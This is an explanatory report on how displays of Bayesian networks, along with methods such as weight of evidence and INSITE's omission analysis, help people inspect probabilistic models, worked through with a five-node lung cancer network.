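# Displays of priors, nodes and conditional probabilities as a way to inspect probabilistic models

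## What a probabilistic model contains and what a display can show

A probabilistic model describes some part of the world with assumptions expressed as probabilities. A model for a chest clinic might contain the chance that a patient smokes, the chance that a smoker has lung cancer, and the chance that an X-ray is positive when the patient has lung cancer. A computer can combine these numbers with the facts about one patient to calculate how likely that patient is to have the disease. The best-known models of this type are Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl named in 1985. Researchers and engineers have since built them for uses including medical diagnosis, forensic science, fault-finding and accident investigation.

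The model's assumptions are explicit numbers, so software can display them for a person to read. But does someone who can see all of a model's probabilities know why the model answered as it did? This matters in practice. Lacave and Díez (2002), in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, recall an experiment with MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, in which physicians were very reluctant to take a machine's advice if they did not understand how the machine had reached it.

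### The parts of a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network consists of variables, arrows between them, and a probability table for each variable. The arrows may not form a cycle, so following them never leads back to the starting point. Each variable is a node, and the values it can take are its states. If an arrow runs from one node to another, the first is a parent of the second.

One example is the lung cancer network from Korb and Nicholson's textbook *Bayesian Artificial Intelligence* (2010). *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) prints it with all its numbers as background to a user study of 124 people. The network has five nodes with two states each: pollution (low or high), smoking (yes or no), cancer (yes or no), X-ray (positive or negative) and dyspnoea (shortness of breath, yes or no). Arrows run from pollution and smoking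 to cancer, and from cancer to the X-ray and dyspnoea.

The probability of high pollution is 0.10 and the probability that the patient smokes is 0.30. These two nodes have no parents, so each needs only a prior, the probability of a state before anyone has looked at the evidence at hand. Cancer has two parents, and therefore needs a conditional probability table, which lists its state probabilities for every combination of the parents' states:

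| Pollution | Smoker | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| high | yes | 0.05 |
| high | no | 0.02 |
| low | yes | 0.03 |
| low | no | 0.001 |

The X-ray is positive with probability 0.90 if the patient has cancer and 0.20 if not. For dyspnoea the figures are 0.65 and 0.30.

Together these tables fix the joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible combination of states. Five two-state nodes have 32 combinations, so anyone who wrote the joint distribution out by hand would need 31 numbers (the last follows from the others, since they add up to one). The network gets by with ten. The rule that rebuilds the whole from the parts is

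P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

or in words: to get the probability of a full combination, look up each node's state in its own table, on the line that matches its parents, and multiply. A breathless smoker with cancer and a positive X-ray who lives in clean air has probability 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.03 × 0.90 × 0.65, which is about 0.0047, or roughly one patient in two hundred.

The network needs ten numbers instead of 31 because some arrows are missing. Leaving out an arrow from pollution to dyspnoea, for example, assumes that dirty air makes people breathless only by giving them cancer. A chest physician would rightly object at once, although the network is only a toy example. A display is useful here because it lets a critic find the assumption, provided that the critic thinks to look for missing arrows.

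### From the tables to an answer

The tables do not contain the prior probability of cancer. To find it one has to go through the four lines of the cancer table and weight each by how common that sort of patient is:

(0.10 × 0.30 × 0.05) + (0.10 × 0.70 × 0.02) + (0.90 × 0.30 × 0.03) + (0.90 × 0.70 × 0.001) = 0.0116

So 1.16 percent of patients have cancer, before a doctor knows anything about them.

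The patient's X-ray now comes back positive. An observed value like this is a finding, and all the findings in a case together are the evidence. The posterior of a state is its probability given the evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior of cancer here, but the calculation is easier to follow with counts of patients. Of 10,000 patients, about 116 have cancer, and 105 of them get a positive X-ray. Of the 9,884 without cancer, 20 percent, or about 1,977, also get a positive X-ray. In total, 2,082 patients have a positive result, and 105 of them, or 5.0 percent, have cancer.

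If the doctor then learns that the patient smokes, the prior probability of cancer becomes 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.03, or 3.2 percent, and the same calculation with the same X-ray gives a posterior of about 13 percent.

None of these three results (1.16, 5.0 and 13 percent) appears in the network's tables. A reader who had memorized the whole display would still have to do the arithmetic or trust that the software did it correctly. With five nodes, this takes a few minutes with a calculator. For large networks, it can be infeasible even for a computer, because exact calculation in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method stays fast in every case as the networks grow.

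### Which nodes can affect which

In the X-ray example, the arrow runs from cancer to X-ray, but the X-ray changed the probability of cancer. It is normal for evidence to work against the direction of an arrow. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) distinguishes predictive reasoning, which follows the arrows from causes to effects, from diagnostic reasoning, which goes back from effects to causes. Whether a finding at one node can change the probabilities at another depends on how the arrows between them meet.

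Smoking, cancer and the X-ray form a chain. If the doctor learns that a patient smokes, the probability of a positive X-ray rises slightly, from 20.8 to 22.2 percent, because the patient is more likely to have cancer. Once the doctor knows whether the patient has cancer, smoking no longer changes that probability. It is 90 percent for any patient with cancer, whether or not they smoke.

The X-ray result and dyspnoea have a common cause, cancer. A positive X-ray raises the probability of dyspnoea from 30.4 to 31.8 percent because it makes cancer more likely, but it has no effect once the doctor knows whether the patient has cancer. Van der Gaag and Renooij (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with Bayesian Networks*, call a path in this condition blocked, and two nodes cannot affect each other if every path between them is blocked.

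Where two arrows meet at a common effect, everything is the other way round. Pollution and smoking both point at cancer. As long as nobody knows anything about the cancer or its symptoms, the path between them is blocked: 30 percent of patients smoke, whatever the air is like. Knowledge of the effect opens the path. Among patients with cancer the probability of smoking is 0.83, since smoking is the most likely source of the disease. If it then turns out that the patient lives in high pollution, the figure falls to 0.52. The pollution already accounts for the cancer to some extent, so there is less need to suppose that the patient smokes. This is explaining away: confirming one cause of an observed effect lowers the probability of another cause. (Clean air has the opposite effect, and pushes the probability of smoking up to 0.93.)

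A finding further down can also open the path. A positive X-ray is indirect evidence of cancer, so learning that pollution is high should again make smoking less likely. The probability that the patient smokes does fall, but only from 0.3206 after the positive X-ray to 0.3200 once the doctor also learns about the high pollution. The arrows show that an influence can pass between two nodes, but not whether it is large enough to matter.

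When two independent causes share an effect that has been observed, the arrows don't show whether evidence for one cause makes the other less probable, which is called explaining away, or more probable. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 1990) gives the exact condition. Explaining away occurs if the probability of the effect with both causes present, multiplied by its probability with both absent, is less than the product of its probabilities with each cause present alone. If the first product is larger, evidence for one cause is also evidence for the other. The paper's example of this second case is a fire, which needs both flammable material and something to ignite it. If there is smoke, finding a can of petrol makes a source of ignition more probable.

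In the cancer table the first product is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 and the second is 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006. The first is much smaller, so explaining away applies, but this depends on the smallest number in the table. If the risk for non-smokers in clean air were 0.02 instead of 0.001, the first product would be 0.001, which is larger than the second. Learning that pollution is high would then raise the probability that a cancer patient smokes from 0.41 to 0.52. The diagram of nodes and arrows is the same in both cases, so anyone who wants to know how evidence about one cause affects the probability of another needs the tables, and needs to know what to compute from them.

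### Three things to explain

The question of why a model answered as it did is not specific enough. Lacave and Díez sort explanation methods by whether they focus on the model, the reasoning or the evidence.

An explanation of the model presents its five nodes, four arrows and tables in words or pictures, without referring to any particular patient. Henrion and Druzdzel call this static explanation and regard it as a prerequisite for dynamic explanation, which shows how beliefs change when evidence arrives.

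Lacave and Díez call the dynamic kind an explanation of reasoning. It may justify a result, such as the 13 percent for the smoker with the positive X-ray, or explain why an expected result did not occur. A doctor who knows that the X-ray picks up 90 percent of cancers may wonder why the posterior is only 5 percent. The reason is that 1,977 healthy patients also have positive results. An explanation may also be hypothetical, showing for example that the posterior would have been 1.3 percent if the same patient had not smoked. Lacave and Díez think that reasoning is harder to explain in Bayesian networks than in older expert systems, because those systems tried to imitate human reasoning, while a Bayesian network follows the rules of probability whether or not people think that way. They also note that an incorrect argument can reach a correct result by accident, so the steps are worth checking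 even when the result looks fine.

Explaining the evidence means looking for the states of the unobserved nodes that best account for what the doctor has seen. The usual choice is the single most probable combination. For a positive X-ray and nothing else, that is a non-smoker in clean air with no cancer and no shortness of breath, at 42 percent, so the best explanation of the X-ray is a false alarm. The 42 percent and the 5 percent come from the same network and the same finding. Both are correct, but they are answers to different questions, and a display that gave a user the wrong one would be misleading.

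Later writers have mostly kept this division. Derks and de Waal add explanation of decisions, which covers whether a user knows enough to act and, if not, what to find out next. They leave explanation of the model out of their own scheme for now, because they want to help users understand how and why a network made a prediction, and they think displays of the model mainly help the people who build it. This implies that a good deal of what software displays has no bearing on the "why", which seems too strong. Nobody could follow the step from 1.16 to 5.0 percent without the X-ray table, although the table alone does not explain that step.

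### Where the numbers come from

The conclusions a reader can draw from a display also depend on where its numbers came from. Experts can draw the arrows and estimate the probabilities, or an algorithm can learn the model from data. *Applied Bayesian Networks Rely on Expert Knowledge and Scarce Data Sharing* (2026), a review of 3,661 papers from 2020 to 2025, found that 48.8 percent built the structure from expert knowledge alone, 7.5 percent combined experts with a learning algorithm, and 30.2 percent used algorithms without experts.

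If an expert set a probability at 0.03, a sceptic can ask the expert for the grounds of that judgement, but if an algorithm estimated it from a set of records, the sceptic has to ask whose records they are and how many there are. The arrows look the same on the screen in both cases, but their meaning can differ. Experts usually draw them from cause to effect. Babakov and colleagues point out that in networks learned from data, the direction of an arrow indicates a probabilistic dependence and need not be causal.

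A dataset can also contain too few cases to recover a network's structure. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, gave three standard learning algorithms 100 cases from the lung cancer network and counted each arrow they would have to add, delete or reverse to recover the true structure as one error. Each algorithm made four errors on a network with only four arrows, probably because the disease is so rare that 100 patients include on average about one with cancer. OpenAI's o3, a language model from 2025, averaged 0.6 errors when given a description of the variables and no cases.

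Language models have thus become another source of structure, beside experts and data, but this network is a weak test of them. It is a standard five-node textbook example, and o3 did almost as well (0.7 errors) when given only the variable names, so it may have already known the answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model reasons rather than recalls, because its errors on larger networks increase when it gets only the names, but that is weak evidence for such a small, familiar network.

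Filling in the tables takes more work than drawing the arrows. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) identifies the tables as the bottleneck in building networks where data are scarce, and proposes that language models supply these numbers too. A reader of such a network would still see 0.03 in a table, but the number would come from a language model rather than an expert or patient records. Often, no complete display is available to read. A survey of 147 applied papers, *Reusability of Bayesian Networks case studies*, found that only 18 percent gave enough information for others to reuse the network, and that requests to authors for a reusable version succeeded in 12 percent of cases.

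This report also concerns models other than Bayesian networks. In many statistical models, a person specifies part of the model and the rest is learned from data. The specified part includes priors over parameters, which are unknown quantities such as the average effect of a drug, and the data are used to update each prior to a posterior. A neural network learns practically everything from data, and its numbers are unlabeled.

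### Four views and four questions

People who want to inspect models through displays disagree about what inspection involves. Some hold that a model is transparent if it is displayed, and *bnRep* (2024), a paper on a collection of published networks, credits Bayesian networks with an "intuitive, transparent structure" that black-box models lack. Others reply that each inference needs its own explanation. For instance, every finding could be scored by its weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the finding's probability if a hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. Some statisticians think a prior means little as a number on a screen, and that one should judge it by simulating data from the model and checking whether such data could plausibly occur. The boldest view is that trained neural networks also hold readable probabilities. On this view,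 their activations, the numbers they compute while processing an input, encode beliefs about the process that generates the data, and a simple model trained for the purpose, called a probe, could extract them.

These views differ on four questions, and evidence could bear on each. The first is whether people understand a model better after seeing its structure. The second is whether displays help them catch a wrong model or a wrong conclusion. The third is whether a different set of arrows would fit the data just as well. The fourth is whether the displayed structure produced the output. In the lung cancer network it did, because the software multiplies the numbers in the tables, but for a neural network somebody has to show that it did.

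## The view that a model on display is a transparent model

People who hold that a model is transparent if it is on display usually start by criticizing black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that where the stakes are high, as in medicine or criminal justice, developers should build interpretable models instead of building a black box and trying to explain it afterwards. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) defines a black box as a model that is proprietary or whose calculations are too complicated for a human to understand. Interpretable models, by contrast, "provide the reasoning process for each prediction".

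Paniego Blanco's (2019) master's thesis, *Visualization and interpretation in large Bayesian networks*, sums up Rudin's reasons. An explanation of a black box is a second model that approximates the first. If it matched perfectly, nobody would need the original, so the explanation must be wrong in places. A judge who knows something about a defendant that is not in the database also cannot work out how it should change a black box's risk score. Rudin denies that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, but concedes that they can take a lot of effort to build. Paniego Blanco then presents Bayesian networks as interpretable models.

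Developers of Bayesian networks make their own version of the argument in *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020), which describes software that groups of analysts use to build networks together. They point out that a Bayesian network accepts only probabilities consistent with one another, and that the software then calculates the consequences without error. So if the analysts get the arrows, the tables and the findings right, the answers will be right too. Anyone who disputes an answer must therefore dispute one of those parts or name a variable the analysts left out.

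The training example is a swimmer, Sam, who fails a drug test at the Olympics. One percent of swimmers take performance-enhancing drugs. The test catches 95 percent of those who do, and gives a false positive for 2 percent of the rest. After a positive first sample, the probability that Sam cheated is 32 percent, and after a positive second sample it is 96 percent. Sam's doctor then confirms that Sam was taking an approved medication that can cause a positive result. The probability drops to 49 percent, far below the 98 percent that the rules require for a ban.

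Both sides in a hearing could use this model to raise objections that they could not raise against a bare output of 49 percent. The defense could question the jump from 32 to 96 percent, which depends on the assumption that errors in the two samples are independent, so that an innocent athlete who takes no medication fails both only once in 2,500 times (0.02 × 0.02). If whatever spoiled one sample always spoiled the other, the second result would add nothing, and the probability would stay at 32 percent. The prosecution could question how often the medication triggers a positive result. The written problem does not give this rate, so somebody had to choose a number for the table. The 49 percent implies a rate of about one in ten, and at one in twenty the answer would be nearly 80 percent.

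A user can also ask questions that the builders never thought of. *BayesL* (2025) presents a formal language for this. In a network for printer faults, for example, a user can ask whether the application is working correctly with a probability of at least 0.995, given that a network printer produces no output, and on the assumption that the data file is corrupt with probability 0.9. (It is.)

A what-if question can sometimes answer a "why" question. In *Decision analysis with influence diagrams using Elvira's explanation facilities*, Luque and Díez describe a medical expert who wondered why a model they were building together recommended against a certain test. They set the model so that doctors did the test anyway, and saw that even after a positive result the disease would be too improbable to justify treatment. The test was not worth doing because its result could not change what the doctors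 did next. Elvira, a research program from several Spanish universities, did not accept results for tests that the model advised against, so they first had to add this option.

### Graphs, bars and tables

The most direct display is the drawn graph, with an oval for each node and an arrow for each link. Designers often put causes near the top and effects near the bottom. The graph has no numbers, so programs such as HUGIN, Netica and Elvira also plot a bar for each state of a node, with a length proportional to the state's probability, and print the percentage beside it. In the lung cancer network, the bars for cancer would start at 1.16 percent for yes and 98.84 percent for no. When the user enters a positive X-ray, the software redraws them at 5.0 and 95.0 percent. The program GeNIe also makes an arrow thicker when more influence passes along it.

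A user usually has to open a menu to see the conditional probability tables, which these bars don't show. Lacave and Díez describe an unusually full set of menus in DIAVAL, a medical expert system that Díez developed in 1994. For each node, the user could see its prior and posterior probability, its causes and effects, its table and a definition. Some links also had a text about the causal mechanism. The definitions matter because nobody could check, for example, the lung cancer network's 0.10 probability of high pollution without knowing how polluted the air has to be to count as high.

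Tables also grow quickly as parents are added. A node with two two-state parents has a table of four lines, but with ten such parents it has 1,024. A heat map, which replaces the numbers with colours, can make a table easier to take in. In *Visualizing the Consequences of Evidence in Bayesian Networks*, Champion and Elkan (2017) mention an earlier proposal to attach a miniature heat map to each arrow, but note that it appears to work only for nodes with a single parent. In the lung cancer network, it would therefore work for the X-ray and dyspnoea but not for cancer, which has the only table that is hard to read at a glance.

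### Colouring the arrows

Elvira's developers found a more compact way to show what is in a table. The program colours each arrow according to the direction of its influence. For this, the states of both nodes need an order, such as absent below present, or mild below moderate below severe. Take an arrow from A to C, where both have the states yes and no, and let b be any combination of states of C's other parents. The rule that Lacave and Díez give is then:

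- The link is positive if P(C = yes | A = yes, b) > P(C = yes | A = no, b) for every b.
- It is negative if the first probability is smaller for every b.
- It is null if the two are equal for every b.
- In all other cases it is unknown.

For nodes with more than two states, a link is positive if higher values of A lead to higher values of C, again for every b. Elvira draws positive links in red, negative links in blue and unknown links in purple. In the lung cancer network, with low pollution ranked below high, the rule gives:

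| Arrow | Comparisons | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution → cancer | smokers: 0.05 > 0.03; non-smokers: 0.02 > 0.001 | positive |
| Smoking → cancer | high pollution: 0.05 > 0.02; low pollution: 0.03 > 0.001 | positive |
| Cancer → X-ray | 0.90 > 0.20 | positive |
| Cancer → dyspnoea | 0.65 > 0.30 | positive |

All four arrows are red. If the modeller had ranked high pollution below low, the first arrow would be blue, even though every probability would stay the same.

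Most links in causal networks are positive, according to Lacave and Díez, so the other colours stand out. If somebody enters the risk for non-smokers in clean air as 0.025 instead of 0.001, high pollution increases the risk for smokers but reduces it for non-smokers in the model, and the arrow turns purple. Luque and Díez report that the colours helped them find faults of this type. But a purple arrow can also be correct. In one of their models, the link from treatment to quality of life is purple because the treatment helps patients who have the disease and harms those who do not.

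If the wrong entry were 0.015, all four arrows would stay red, since pollution and smoking would each still increase the risk in every case. But learning that a cancer patient lives in high pollution would make it more probable that the patient smokes, instead of less probable, and the colours would not show that error.

### Comparing cases

When the software redraws the bars after a new finding, the old ones disappear, and the user has to remember them. BayesiaLab, a commercial program, deals with this by overlaying a node's prior and posterior bars. Elvira can store several evidence cases, each with a set of findings and the resulting probabilities. The first is the prior case, which has no findings. For the lung cancer patient, the cancer node could have bars for 1.16 percent (no findings), 5.0 percent (positive X-ray) and 13 percent (positive X-ray and smoker). Elvira prints figures only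 for the current case, and the user compares the others by the length of their bars.

Elvira also colours the nodes to show whether a probability has gone up or down since the previous case, or since any other case the user picks. The colour can depend on that choice. After the positive X-ray, the probability of high pollution rises from 10 to 10.58 percent. When the doctor learns that the patient smokes, it falls to 10.57 percent, because smoking partly explains the suspected cancer. The probability is now higher than in the prior case but lower than in the previous one. Both comparisons are correct, but no doctor would care about a drop that small, and in a network with hundreds of nodes most changes may be like that.

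### Networks too large to read

Champion and Elkan think a network becomes hard to navigate at around 20 variables. One remedy is to hide groups of nodes. In GeNIe, a user can collapse a group into a single submodel and open it again when needed. Another is to give each variable an importance factor and display only those above a threshold, which the user can lower to see more detail. Both help, but groups and factors fixed in advance don't adapt to the case, so they may hide a variable that hardly matters for most patients but is decisive for the current one.

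Champion and Elkan therefore calculate what is relevant from the evidence. The user chooses two sets of findings, one of which may be empty, and the software computes the probabilities of every node under each. It draws the first distribution as a pie chart inside the node and the second as a ring around it. Each variable X also gets a relevance score, where P₁ and P₂ are its probabilities under the two sets:

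r(X) = Σₓ [P₁(x) − P₂(x)] × ln[P₁(x) / P₂(x)]

This is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero if nothing has changed. For the lung cancer network before and after a positive X-ray, the scores are 0.058 for cancer, 0.0020 for smoking, 0.0009 for dyspnoea and 0.0004 for pollution. The program keeps the charts for the highest-scoring nodes, up to a percentage the user sets, and shrinks and dims the rest.

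Champion and Elkan tried this on a network of 67 variables learned from 10,000 records of the 1990 US census. They asked what changes when a person is known to have income from interest, dividends or rent. The twelve variables that changed most included place of birth, ancestry and means of travel to work. None of the three variables directly linked to that income was among the twelve, so a reader who followed the arrows outward from the finding would have looked first at variables that changed less. Champion and Elkan suggest that effects can amplify from link to link, or combine where several paths meet. Only the second suggestion can be right, because the data processing inequality shows that this divergence cannot grow along a single chain.

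The score also measures the size of a change in probability, not its importance. It is 0.021 when a rare disease goes from 0.1 to 1 percent, and 0.097 when a common complaint goes from 30 to 45 percent. A doctor would often care more about the disease, but the filter would drop it first. Champion and Elkan propose letting users weight the states to correct for this, though someone would then have to choose the weights.

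Geneticists work with far larger networks. Bernaola, Michiels and colleagues (2023), in *Learning massive interpretable gene regulatory networks of the human brain*, built a web program, BayeSuites, for networks of about 20,000 genes. Each node is one gene's activity level, which follows a normal distribution whose mean is a constant plus a weighted sum of its parents' levels. This formula replaces probability tables and reduces the calculations to matrix arithmetic, so the program can update the whole network in less than 30 seconds. It draws all the genes at once, places connected genes close together around the most connected ones, and can colour genes by the disease a database associates with them. A user can fix the level of one gene or a group of genes, then open any other gene to see its distribution before and after the change as two curves.

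In a network of 20,000 genes, someone still has to choose which ones to open. For a related program from the same laboratory, Paniego Blanco added a list that ranks the genes by Kullback–Leibler divergence and an option to zoom in on those that changed most. These are good tools, but they change what it means to inspect the model. Although biologists can look up and dispute any weight, they cannot read them all, and which ones they read depends on the algorithms for layout, grouping and ranking. If a black box is a model whose calculations are too complicated for a human to understand, then a network of this size is one, even though each of its parts can be inspected.

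### What the standard interfaces offer now

The basic display has changed little since Lacave and Díez wrote their review in 2002. *A Guide to Bayesian Networks Software Packages for Structure and Parameter Learning* (2025) lists graphical interfaces for GeNIe, updated in 2025, and BayesiaLab, last updated in 2023. There are also more models to inspect than there used to be. *bnRep* provides over 200 published networks in the programming language R, and BayesFusion, the company behind GeNIe, has a repository of 46 interactive models.

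*BayesInsights* (Kirbas, Sarro and Williams, 2026) describes a new interface from the financial data company Bloomberg that shows managers how the working conditions of software engineers affect each other. Its networks come from an internal survey with more than 2,000 responses, and each node is one survey question with a bar for each answer. When the user clicks on a bar to fix that answer, the other bars move almost at once (a query takes 24 milliseconds on average). Before the tool went into use, eight in-house experts rated 24 proposed links by strength, and as a result the developers removed two links and added three. The experts could object to individual links without knowing how the software calculates anything, which is what supporters of open models hope for.

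Of the 24 mostly senior employees who filled in a questionnaire after a demonstration, 75 percent found the outputs easy to interpret, and 83 percent said they clearly understood how changing one factor affected the others. These are opinions, and nobody checked whether the employees could predict or explain a result. Their requests are more informative. The most common was for plain-language summaries of what had changed and why. Several people wanted to know how strong the influences were and how confident they could be in them. Another recurring request was to put the inputs and results at the top of the screen, with the network diagram underneath for reference. The employees liked the tool, but for many of them the graph did not explain the result.

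Whether a Bayesian network is transparent also depends partly on who has access to it. Bloomberg has not released the data or the code for its networks, and the probabilities in the published picture are made up to protect sensitive information. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* counts proprietary models as black boxes, so by its definition these networks are black boxes to everyone outside the firm.

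### Description and comprehension

Lacave and Díez objected to this view long before the Bloomberg questionnaire. They distinguish between explanations meant for description, which show what is in the model or its intermediate results, and explanations meant for comprehension, which try to make the user understand what follows from the model and how each finding affects the conclusion. They class the drawn graph, with its menus and tables, as description only, along with the usual probability bars, which describe the results of the reasoning. In their view, Elvira's evidence cases do aim at comprehension, because they let a user follow the changes from one finding to the next.

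This point identifies a gap in the argument for interpretable models, though it concerns what displays are for and does not prove that people fail to understand them. In a small decision tree, a person can follow one branch from top to bottom, and that branch is the reasoning for the prediction. A Bayesian network has no such branch, because each probability can combine many cases. Even the prior probability of cancer is a sum over four types of patient, and the posterior after a positive X-ray also depends on all the healthy people with positive results. Each number in the tables has a meaning, but the tables do not show the promised "reasoning process for each prediction".

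Users who know what to ask can get at the reasoning themselves through what-if questions, as Luque and Díez did with the medical test. Luque and Díez had built the model, and their expert had a specific doubt. Derks and de Waal observe that what-if questions are not always intuitive to formulate, especially when they run from effects back to causes or from one cause to another. A doctor who wants to know which of ten findings produced a diagnosis could remove any one of them, or any combination, and see how the probability changes. That makes 1,023 possible questions, and the graph, bars and tables don't show which to ask first.

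## The view that each inference needs its own explanation

Since the 1980s, some researchers have argued that identifying the findings behind a conclusion is a separate task from displaying the model. Software has to do it again for each case, because a conditional probability table that determines one patient's diagnosis can be irrelevant to the next patient's.

Lacave and Díez think that Bayesian networks need explanation even more than older expert systems did, because correct probabilistic reasoning doesn't come naturally to people. Sember and Zukerman (2013), in *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks*, a paper first presented in 1989, give an example of a correct answer that a user wouldn't expect. A node has three competing hypotheses. New evidence from its causes raises the support for the first hypothesis from 0.30 to 0.33, so a user would expect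 belief in it to rise, but it falls from 0.452 to 0.429. This happens because the same evidence raised support for the second hypothesis by more, from 0.38 to 0.46, and other evidence had already all but ruled out the third, so the first two were competing only with each other. A full display would contain all these numbers, but few readers would work out the reason from them. Sember and Zukerman's program explains it in a few sentences.

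Henrion and Druzdzel asked whether we are "forced to choose between the unreliable and the inexplicable", because they saw that systems that imitate human reasoning inherit its errors, while systems that follow probability theory are hard to understand. To look for an answer, they had people think aloud about a puzzle. Harry sneezes in a new acquaintance's house, and he could have a cold or be allergic to a cat. He then sees small paw-prints, and later hears a small dog bark. Most people said that the paw-prints made a cold less likely, and that the bark made it more likely again because the dog could have left the prints. Both answers are right, but people hardly used numbers.

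This suggests a weaker premise than Lacave and Díez's. In small problems at least, people seem able to follow the direction of probabilistic reasoning but unfamiliar with the arithmetic. If so, an explanation could translate the arithmetic into a form people already use. Researchers have tried several such forms, and each addresses a slightly different "why" question.

### Weight of evidence

The simplest translation is a score for each finding, which tells the user how strongly it counts for or against a hypothesis. For a hypothesis h and a finding e, the weight of evidence is

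W(h : e) = log₂ [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A finding with a score of one bit doubles the odds of the hypothesis, and a score of minus one bit halves them. The scores can be added because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by the ratio in the brackets, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the measure in 1950. In 1984, Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones proposed setting out the scores like a company's balance sheet, with findings for the hypothesis on one side and findings against it on the other, according to *Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks* (Šutovský, 2013). Madigan, Mosurski and Almond later turned this evidence balance sheet into a graphical display for Bayesian networks.

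In the lung cancer network, the ratio for a positive X-ray is 0.90 / 0.20, or 4.5, so the X-ray is worth 2.17 bits. Smoking is worth 1.49 bits, since 82.5 percent of patients with cancer smoke and only 29.4 percent of the others do. If the doctor already knows that the patient lives in high pollution, explaining away again applies, and smoking is worth only 0.82 bits. Among such patients, 51.7 percent of those with cancer smoke, against 29.4 percent of those without.

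Here are two balance sheets for one patient, a smoker in high pollution who has a positive X-ray but no shortness of breath:

| Entry | Pollution entered first (bits) | Smoking entered first (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of cancer | −6.41 | −6.41 |
| High pollution | +1.34 | +0.67 |
| Smoker | +0.82 | +1.49 |
| Positive X-ray | +2.17 | +2.17 |
| No shortness of breath | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Final odds of cancer | −3.08 | −3.08 |

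The final odds correspond to a probability of 10.6 percent. The sheet makes it easy to see why this figure is so low even though three of the four findings point to cancer. The disease is rare, so the patient's log odds start at −6.41 bits, and a doctor who had forgotten this prior would find it on the first line.

The sheet is less good at showing how much each finding contributed. In the first column pollution counts for more than smoking, and in the second for less than half as much, although the patient and the model are the same. Lacave and Díez point out that such results depend on the order in which the user enters the evidence. The order matters for pollution and smoking because they are two causes of one effect. It doesn't matter for the X-ray or the shortness of breath, because once the doctor knows whether the patient has cancer, neither depends on any other finding. Averaging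 over both orders would give smoking 1.15 bits, but no doctor would gain exactly that much evidence from learning that the patient smokes, whatever the doctor already knew. Smoking therefore has no single measure of importance in this network, and a display with only one column would hide that.

Madigan and his co-authors also showed how evidence weakens as it passes through the network. The positive X-ray provides 2.17 bits about cancer but only 0.14 bits about smoking, which is one arrow further on. If the doctor knew for certain that the patient had cancer, that knowledge would provide 3.46 bits about smoking. The display shows both the potential strength of a link and the strength in use, so a user could see that the link between cancer and smoking is strong but that little evidence is passing through it. The method requires a network in which only one path connects each finding to the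 hypothesis, and most real networks have several.

A weight of evidence also compares only two hypotheses at a time. PATHFINDER, an early expert system for lymph node diseases, drew weights of evidence as bars, but always between two diseases or two groups of diseases. Bits also may not match how people judge a change in probability. Lacave and Díez cite an experiment by Elsaesser and Henrion in which the phrases people chose for a change depended more on the difference between the two probabilities than on their ratio. The X-ray's 2.17 bits raise a probability of 1.16 percent to 5.0 percent, but they would raise a probability of 50 percent to 82 percent. Most people would probably call the second change much larger.

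### Leaving findings out

Jaap Suermondt's program INSITE, from 1992, avoids the problem of order by starting with all the findings in place and asking what would change if some of them were missing. It measures the change with cross-entropy. If E is all the evidence, F the findings left out and d a state of the node D that the user wants explained, the cost of omitting F is

cost(F) = Σ_d P(d | E) × log [P(d | E) / P(d | E without F)]

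The cost is zero if the omission makes no difference. For the same patient, with logarithms to base 2, it comes to:

| Left out | Probability of cancer | Cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6% | 0 |
| Positive X-ray | 2.6% | 0.106 |
| No shortness of breath | 19.1% | 0.039 |
| Smoking | 6.3% | 0.019 |
| High pollution | 6.9% | 0.013 |
| Smoking and high pollution | 2.6% | 0.105 |

The user tells INSITE how far the posterior could move without mattering to them, and INSITE calculates a threshold from the answer. A set of findings is sufficient if leaving out all the others changes the posterior by no more than the threshold, and explanatory if leaving out the set itself changes it by more. A finding is crucial if it belongs to every set that is both sufficient and explanatory. With a threshold of 0.03 bits, the positive X-ray is crucial, because no combination of the other findings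 brings the posterior close enough to 10.6 percent.

To be sure of finding the right sets, the program has to test every combination of findings. The number of combinations doubles with each new finding, so thirty findings have more than a billion. INSITE therefore estimates how long the full search would take and, if that is too long, leaves out one finding at a time instead. This quicker analysis can miss findings that matter jointly, as the last two lines of the table show. At the same threshold, it would keep the X-ray and the absence of shortness of breath, and drop both smoking and pollution. Leaving out either smoking or pollution makes little difference while the other remains, but leaving out both makes a difference of 0.105 bits, about as much as leaving out the X-ray.

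Suermondt foresaw this, so after the quick analysis INSITE leaves out all the rejected findings together and treats the selection as unreliable if the result changes by more than the threshold. The check would work for this patient, but it would show only that something is missing. Identifying what is missing would require the search that INSITE had just ruled out as too slow.

INSITE next separates supporting findings from conflicting ones. All the evidence raised the probability of cancer from 1.16 to 10.6 percent. Without the finding that the patient had no shortness of breath, the probability would have been 19.1 percent. That finding worked against the others, so INSITE marks it as conflicting. The distinction is clear if the node has two states. With more states, a finding can support the overall change in one state's probability and oppose the change in another's.

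Finally, INSITE looks for the paths along which the evidence reached its target:

1. It uses the arrows alone to discard every node that cannot matter, given what the user has observed.
2. It lists the remaining paths from each important finding to the target. Where several of them pass through the same bottleneck, it analyses the shared part only once.
3. It drops a path if some node along it has hardly changed its probability, on the reasoning that little evidence can have passed through. It makes an exception for nodes where two arrows of the path meet above a finding, because such a node can pass influence between its parents even if its own probability stays put.
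4. It removes arrows from the remaining paths and recalculates, to see how much each contributed and in which direction.

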